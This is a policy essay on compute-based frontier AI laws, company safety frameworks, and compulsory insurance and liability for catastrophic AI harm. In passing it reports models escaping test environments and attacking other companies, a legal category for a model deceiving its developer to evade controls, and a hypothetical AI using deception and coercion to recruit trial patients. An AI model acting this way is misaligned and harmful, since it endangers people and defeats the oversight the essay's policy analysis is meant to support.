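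The size conditions fit the industry better than California's. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on development and earned $60 million would count as large. Under California's $500 million revenue condition, it would have only the light duties. A laboratory with no sales would still be in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the compute and size thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

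In the top tier, the verification organisation holds the licence, not the AI developer. To get it, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It then assesses whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking whether the developer has followed its own framework. It reports at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

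Registration in the middle tier also resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill does not make it conditional on the safety of any model.

Safeguards are "acceptable" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple comparison, even though no aviation authority would accept that risk of catastrophe. Regulations could set a stricter standard, but the definition alone allows a large risk if the promised benefits are large enough.

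Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill because it lets competing organisations improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. According to Fathom (2026), the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. One concern is that lenient verifiers might win more business from the companies they assess. The bill has rules against conflicts of interest and requires an annual report on the verifiers' independence. However, it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the licence would be their main penalty for careless work.

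The bill as introduced is also weak when an assessment is unfavourable but there is no emergency. When a verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is enough. The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although it allows for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early.

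If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for most other violations. These orders would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use that risk to justify informal instructions like those the White House gave OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

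As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such obligations. The bill would replace these three sets of duties with one that has stronger verification, but states could no longer experiment with stricter rules.

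On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal one, extend independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The last change would close the gap that Fathom identified. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

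The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it has to start again. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Trahan's revision is a better guide to the next version than the July text. That version's passage remains uncertain under a Republican president.

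The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), uses dollar thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and brought their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order the operator to slow down or shut off those systems.

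### Testing intervals in company frameworks

Companies had adopted the two-stage design before any of these laws took effect. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. These early policies used compute to decide when to test a model, not whether it was large enough to need testing. They measured effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in algorithms.

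Anthropic promised to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last evaluation, even during training, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set the interval at a twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

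Suppose the last tested model had an effective compute of 10^25 and the next run will reach 10^26. A developer that tests at every doubling of effective compute pauses the run to test at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25, then tests the finished model. A fourfold interval requires only one test during the run, at 4 × 10^25, and a sixfold interval also requires one, at 6 × 10^25. The aim is to find a dangerous ability before the model has gone far beyond it, so the warning level in each test must be low enough to allow for what the model may learn before the next one.

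The multiples also correspond to calendar time. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. It then doubles about every three months, quadruples every six and grows sixfold every eight. These are industry averages, and a single large run can cover several intervals within weeks.

The method assumes that abilities grow steadily with effective compute. But the GPT-3 family's jump in arithmetic and the gains from reinforcement learning suggest that they may not. Tests at fixed dates give some protection against such surprises.

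In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold multiple but extended the time limit to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped its twofold interval and tied tests mainly to planned releases and significant changes in capability. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold interval with a more general commitment to regular testing. Anthropic's February 2026 policy centres on risk reports, due every three to six months, and a published roadmap of safety goals. Compute thus became less important in company policies just as American states were writing it into law. One plausible reason is that regulators need a sign that outsiders can check, while companies already know when they have a stronger model.

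### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Besides changing the testing schedule, the February 2026 policy dropped Anthropic's unconditional pledge, in place since 2023, to stop training or releasing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. The pledge was the strongest part of the second stage, because a bad test result could stop the company's main business. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

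The case for the change is that a pause by one developer might not make anybody safer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over research and policy. The case against is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. A company that will stop only when it is well ahead has promised to stop only when it has the least to lose. OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom in 2025, when it said it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

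Both arguments depend on the decision being voluntary. If a law imposed the same pause on every developer within its reach, none of them could exploit it to get ahead of the others. The dropped pledge is therefore better evidence that unilateral commitments are hard to keep under competition than that pauses are a bad idea.

### When a published commitment becomes binding

SB 53 turns part of a company's policy into a legal duty. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law or it can face a civil penalty. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release, releasing a model without that test is a violation. Before 2026, breaking that promise would mainly have damaged the company's reputation.

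Developers still write their own commitments. If a framework commits the company to "consider" further safeguards, the Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce, so careful companies have a reason to use vague wording. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting officials set minimum requirements for every framework.

A developer can also change its promises. If it materially modifies its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good or the new framework to be as strict as the old one. So even if a company had put a pledge to pause in its statutory framework, it could have legally removed the pledge.

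Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company make ambitious promises in one document and enforceable ones in the other. The law still applies to the voluntary document in part, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition would apply to a company that claimed to have run tests it never ran, but probably not to one that honestly announced a change of mind.

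An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's own safety commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level. OpenAI denied any violation. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but argued that the requirement applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A court deciding such a case would have to interpret a technical policy written by the defendant.

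### Compliance and effect so far

There is little public evidence on compliance. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but only from 1 January 2027, after the law's first year. New York's duties had not begun by early December 2026, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

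The effect of the laws is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. Anthropic and OpenAI then helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to a journalist cited by Broadband Breakfast, which may explain why the requirements resemble existing company practice. A framework published in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything, unless the company had no comparable framework before or the new one makes more precise commitments.

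The attack on Hugging Face could fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, however much compute the models had used. The definition covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights only if this causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries were reported. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it meets the law's very high damage threshold. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. These limits support the state's explanation that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

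The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours if the models had used more than 10^26 operations. The AI Kill Switch Act would be less likely to cover the attack, although Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in an internal evaluation. It also covers only systems that an operator offers to others, and the attack involved an unreleased model.

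Penalties differ enough to affect how seriously companies take these duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that turnover. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty could reach $30 million for a violation that lasted a month. The small state penalties may still deter companies, since a public finding of dishonesty could hurt them in later lawsuits or with customers, but nobody has yet shown that they do. According to the National Law Review, California's penalties apply to large frontier developers, so they add little pressure on smaller ones to meet their lighter duties.

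A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still release an unsafe model. It could find that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, judge its own safeguards sufficient, publish a summary of the assessment and release the model. This would not violate SB 53 if the developer's framework allowed it and its statements were honest. An Illinois auditor could likewise confirm that the company had followed its framework, even if the framework was weak. Of the laws in the table, only the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk itself and lets a regulator remove the model from the market.

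A reasonable argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators who don't know which safeguards work could easily require the wrong ones, and consistent reports would help them learn. But disclosure is useful only if somebody can act on what it reveals. A regulator that reads a troubling assessment but can't order a correction must rely on persuasion, a lawsuit or a new law, all of which may come after the model is released.

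## Requiring insurance above a threshold

Most disclosure laws let a developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Compulsory insurance gives an outside company a financial stake in that decision. Before going ahead, the developer must find an insurer willing to pay for the harm its model might do, and the insurer will want to know how likely that harm is. Liability law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, so the argument for requiring insurance starts with situations where liability fails.

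### Harm larger than the company

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

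Suppose a developer with $5 billion to lose runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. In general, the developer's expected loss is

p × min(H, A)

where p is the yearly probability of the disaster, H is the harm, A is what the developer has to lose, and "min" means the smaller of the two. The other $95 million falls on victims and taxpayers.

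Suppose the law requires $20 billion of insurance. The insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year on average, so its premium has to cover that, plus its costs and a margin for uncertainty.

| Who bears the expected harm each year | Without insurance | With $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, from its own assets | $5 million | $5 million |
| Insurer, which recovers it through the premium | None | $20 million |
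| Victims and taxpayers | $95 million | $75 million |

The premium raises the developer's yearly cost from $5 million to at least $25 million. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of disaster by spending $10 million a year on better security, which would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Without insurance, the developer would save only $2.5 million, so the spending would not pay for itself. With insurance, it would also save $10 million in premium if the insurer noticed the improvement and lowered its price to match, so the spending would pay for itself. If the same improvement cost $20 million, the developer would still reject it, even though it would be well worth the money to society.

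If the insurer can't tell a secure developer from an insecure one, the premium stays at $20 million whatever the developer does. That premium discourages the project but gives the developer no reason to run it more safely. Insurance also does little to limit the size of the worst disasters. Containing the damage to $50 billion instead of $100 billion would save neither company any money, because together they lose $25 billion either way.

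This arithmetic leaves out the premium's effect on overconfident developers. Cristian Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A premium replaces a very uncertain future loss with a certain bill today, which even an overconfident developer has to take into account.

### Which developers are judgment-proof

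Trout's later paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown a great deal since then, so they are now more likely to be able to pay that much.

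The result surprised Trout, who had earlier presented companies' inability to pay damages in full as the industry's main problem. He now gives at least as much weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and companies' neglect of safety research because competitors would share the benefit. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

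His test leaves out the largest disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no company could pay. Insurers couldn't cover a harm large enough to bankrupt the biggest technology companies, and those companies can pay for smaller harms themselves. An insurance duty for them therefore needs some other justification, such as making them get an outside opinion on the risk. The original argument still holds for smaller frontier developers.

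### Insurance depends on liability

A liability policy pays only when the insured company legally owes compensation. Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this objection to a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their own costs. Suppose victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care (negligence), and could do so after only one disaster in four. The insurer's expected payout in the example then falls from $20 million to $5 million, and a competitive premium should fall with it.

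Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers it because negligence law only encourages developers to adopt established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Trout adds that courts tend to judge care by common industry practice, so under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

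Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect if it greatly increases their cost of insuring against injury but makes AI only a little safer.

Existing compute-based laws do little to settle who pays for harm. California's SB 53 does not focus on assigning liability (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), and the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). If either jurisdiction required insurance without changing its liability rules, the policies would cover only what developers already owe under more general law.

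No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. The compute-based laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require it. Trout, writing in December 2025, treats such a requirement as a large departure from current practice.

### Model laws that tie liability to compute

The closest proposal so far is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm but wouldn't require them to carry insurance. It suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations but lets each state choose the number. Catastrophic harm includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

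The bill uses compute to identify the company, then covers any of its models that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought and could cause catastrophic harm. A developer with one run above 10^26 would therefore also be liable for a smaller model that met both conditions. When several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance because one distilled another's, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. This makes it more likely that at least one developer can pay, but it doesn't help if the model has only one developer and that developer is bankrupt.

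A state that wanted to add compulsory insurance to this bill would need to change one clause, which voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The clause is aimed at developers that pass their liability on to business customers, but it could also void insurance policies, because an insurer promises to indemnify and defend its policyholder. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but no insurer would want to depend on that.

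Aguirre's liability scheme in Keep the Future Human likewise has no insurance duty. It makes developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems strictly liable, but exempts models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than his proposed ceiling on training. A developer could claim the exemption by supplying a credible estimate of its compute. Aguirre would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The threat of prison could deter executives even if their company couldn't pay damages, but only from conduct that a court would consider outrageous.

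The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 ranked models partly by compute and included changes to civil liability. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) lists these changes among the bill's key policies, along with permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers, but does not list insurance.

### Who must insure, and from when

Trout prefers a duty that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and requires at least $2 billion of cover, for named catastrophic risks only. A compute threshold is a reasonably good way to identify those developers. The alternative is a broad duty that would make many developers and business users buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident. He expects this to achieve little, because companies already insure against most small accidents and customers punish developers whose products often fail.

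He would not let a company meet the requirement with a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Weil would let a developer insure itself if its investors supplied enough capital. Their disagreement is about what the insurance is for. Extra capital is enough if the only problem is that a developer can't pay for the harm. But if the developer also misjudges the risk, its captive will probably make the same mistake, and only an independent insurer can correct it.

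The duty to insure could begin at training, internal use or release. Weil would start it at deployment, so that a developer that could neither afford a policy nor self-insure could not deploy the model. By then the insurer can examine test results. But a duty that starts at public release would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Starting before internal use would cover such incidents, as well as theft of the finished weights.

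Requiring insurance before training starts gives the insurer the most influence, since it could insist on better security or refuse to cover the run. But this is also when the insurer knows least about the model. One compromise is to require modest cover before training and more before internal use or release, once tests have shown what the model can do.

The duty to insure also has to continue after release, because a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The Future of Life Institute proposes holding developers liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from open weights for five years after release. An insurance policy that expired after one year, or when the company closed, would leave most of that period uninsured.

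### What the policy must cover

If the law doesn't specify which risks a policy must cover, insurers can exclude the ones that matter most. Trout would therefore prohibit exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The law must also specify whether the policy covers deliberate misuse by a customer or thief. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security measures were inadequate.

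Liability insurance does not cover some harms. Weil gives the example of a company that releases an open model. Foreign competitors learn from it, so another company feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible for that. He also doubts that liability can deal with political disinformation.

Developers could prove they have cover by sending the regulator a certificate before each stage, stating the amount, the dates and any exclusions. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best, because a weak insurer might be unable to pay after a disaster. The law would also have to require notice before cancellation and specify what happens to a model already in use when its cover ends. Requiring the developer to withdraw the model immediately would let the insurer shut down a major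 service by cancelling one contract, but allowing the developer to continue would give it little reason to renew.

### Setting the amount of cover

A law could set the amount of cover by training compute, by the model's tested abilities or by the largest loss it might cause. The table applies three invented rules to three invented models. The compute rule requires $1 billion of cover for every 10^26 operations. The capability rule requires $15 billion for a model with a dangerous ability and $1 billion otherwise. The loss rule requires cover for the worst plausible loss, up to $20 billion, because insurers won't sell more.

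| Model | By compute | By tested ability | By worst plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with 5 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous ability found | $5 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Distilled model with 10^25 operations, gives expert help with cyberattacks | $100 million | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Biological model with 10^23 operations, helps design pathogens | $1 million | $15 billion | $20 billion |

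If compute determines the amount of insurance required, the two most dangerous models need the least cover. They would need none if the duty applied only above 10^26 operations. The advantage of using compute is that everyone knows the required amount before training.

Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and was still proposing this in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026). This follows the danger more closely, but someone has to decide how much cover to require for a given test result. In the example, finding a dangerous ability raises the required cover by $14 billion, so the insurer or regulator should choose the testers.

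The worst-loss rule is best suited to compensating victims, since it starts from what they might need. But for AI the worst plausible loss may be far more than anyone can insure. All three models in the table then need the same $20 billion of insurance, regardless of which is more dangerous. The law could instead use a less extreme case, such as the largest loss with at least a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, but nobody can yet calculate that figure reliably.

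Compute is an even worse basis for the price of cover than for the amount. Claims depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how well the developer protects it. A model that its developer secures and never releases poses much less risk than one trained with the same compute that millions of people use. An unsigned memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, describes two laboratories that an insurer puts in the same price band although only one tests its models rigorously. If their expected claims are $10 million and $30 million and both pay $20 million, the safer laboratory subsidises the riskier one. An insurer that priced by compute would charge two developers the same whenever they trained with the same number of operations, even if their risks differed.

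Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely at first on crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations. Even these could discourage companies from deploying AI too quickly or too widely. Insurers could still encourage care by refusing to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

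Weil sees insurance as support for a more ambitious change to liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for that risk after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add the $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

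This approach avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays while it is still solvent. But the amount depends heavily on the court's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Punitive damages would be $200 million if the chance was 0.02% and $20 billion if it was 2%. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury sees how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to decide beforehand.

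The example also leaves out the chance that no smaller accident reveals the danger. If a system that dangerous had only a one-in-ten chance of causing such an accident and a successful lawsuit, a developer deciding whether to deploy it would expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion. To make the developer face the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer after all. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly if such accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent catastrophes.

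Compulsory insurance would make large awards collectible and bring in a more cautious decision-maker before deployment. But some American states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, because they hold that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. Legislators would have to change that rule, as well as the usual requirement to show malice or recklessness before punitive damages are awarded. They would also have to persuade courts to accept punitive damages of 200 times the ordinary compensation, as in the clinical trial.

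### Trout's nuclear precedent

In his 2024 paper, Trout draws on nuclear power to propose that frontier developers should have strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure it.

Exclusive liability is meant to save insurance capacity. Without it, the developer, the cloud provider and the business customer might each need a policy for the same disaster. The limit on liability keeps premiums affordable, and Trout argues that a high limit would reduce safety little because bankruptcy limits liability anyway. He doubts that developers would take any more care if the limit were much above $200 billion.

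He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what they find. A mutual insurer, which belongs to the companies it insures, covers other nuclear losses and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

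In the 2025 paper, Trout recommends that AI developers form a mutual insurer. If they don't, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may have a commercial interest in a market for this insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee, based on their risk, to cover risks that no insurer will take.

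### How Price-Anderson works

The American system for nuclear plants, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is the closest working example of these ideas. It pays for an accident in two layers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's adjustments of 2023 and 2024, the operator must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

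Operators pay the contributions only after an accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The industry can therefore promise a large sum without setting the money aside, but victims depend on the other operators staying solvent. Once the $16 billion is spent, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides whether to provide more.

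Critics call this limit a subsidy because the operators don't pay for the risk above it. Its value depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm above the limit would be $84,000 a year. For the AI developer in the first example, whose yearly chance of disaster was 0.1%, it would be $84 million.

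Kierans and colleagues point out that a limit on liability doesn't limit the harm. Weil thinks the arrangement makes sense only if its main purpose is to compensate victims. In his view, regulators know how to keep nuclear plants safe by other means, but no comparable rules exist for advanced AI, so developers should bear the largest risks themselves.

Trout's reply that bankruptcy limits liability anyway is persuasive for a small company. After a $100 billion disaster, victims would receive much more from a $16 billion scheme than from suing a developer with $5 billion. But if the developer had $200 billion, the $16 billion limit would save it $84 billion at the victims' expense. A limit that suits electricity companies could therefore greatly benefit Alphabet or Microsoft, though Trout's suggested limit of $200 billion would largely avoid this.

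The shared contributions may be easier to adapt. A proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company can't pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, as nuclear operators do. A compute threshold could determine who belongs to the group, but the group would be small. If it had ten developers, each would have to promise $1.6 billion to raise $16 billion. Members would also be inspecting direct competitors, whose training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

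## Whether insurers can cover catastrophic AI risk

A duty to insure can work only if an insurer will sell the cover. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning is partly legal self-protection, since companies going public routinely disclose many risks, as a finance professor notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But insurers and brokers describe the market similarly.

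### The conditions for insurance

Private insurers can cover a risk if they can estimate how often losses will occur, if the losses are largely independent of one another, if their size is limited, and if having cover doesn't make the policyholder much more careless. These conditions simplify a longer list published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner of Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged generative AI against nine such criteria and found that it failed three and was doubtful on five more, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be harder to insure than generative AI in general on almost every criterion.

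The most obvious difficulty is estimating how often catastrophes would happen, because no frontier model has yet caused one and insurers have no claims data. Suppose ten developers had each worked for five years without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly chance per developer could still be as high as 6%, so the expected payout on a $20 billion policy could be anything from almost nothing to $1.2 billion a year. To show that the chance was below the 0.1% assumed in the earlier insurance example, insurers would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, and AI would have changed greatly long before then.

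Insurers can sometimes use test results instead of past claims to estimate risk. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. An underwriter can run such a tool thousands of times and count its mistakes, but can't estimate the frequency of catastrophes that way. Insurers also can't examine the strongest models closely. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

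Insurers need far more money in reserve when losses can happen all at once than when they are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to businesses that use AI, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and the total will be between $80 million and $120 million in about 95 years out of 100. But if all the businesses use the same model and every claim comes from a fault in it, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs a hundred times that amount available. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the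 Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

A duty limited to frontier developers has the opposite problem, because there are too few of them for losses to average out. If ten developers each had a 0.1% chance per year of a $20 billion disaster, premiums that matched the expected cost would be $20 million each per year, and the insurer would need a century to collect $20 billion. There is about a 10% chance that one of them would have a disaster in the first ten years, when the insurer would have collected at most $2 billion. Their risks may not be independent either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other companies.

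Insurers can cover part of a very large loss because every policy has a limit. For example, an insurer can sell $20 billion of cover against a disaster that might cost $1 trillion, leaving the rest uninsured. But even with a limit on each policy, one event can trigger thousands of policies at once.

Whether insurance makes developers careless depends largely on how well insurers can observe them. In a mid-2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it when they sold policies. A frontier developer that had to buy a very large policy would probably have to reveal more to its insurers.

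These failures make catastrophic cover limited and expensive, but not necessarily impossible. Private insurers cover nuclear plants, although a reactor accident could cost far more than their policies would pay.

### What insurers sell and exclude

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and it may require them to pay for AI losses they never priced. Many are now trying to limit it. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the main one, general liability policies do not cover injury, property damage or advertising claims caused by generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

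By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The Information* reported in April that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives the insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

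Brokers, who earn their living by arranging cover, are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh's chief executive warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

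A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but their limits are far below what a catastrophe would require.

| Cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla AI, largest limit per customer | $25 million |
| Munich Re, largest limit for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, largest limit per customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million |
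| Trout's minimum for a frontier developer | $2 billion |
| Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could provide | About $20 billion |

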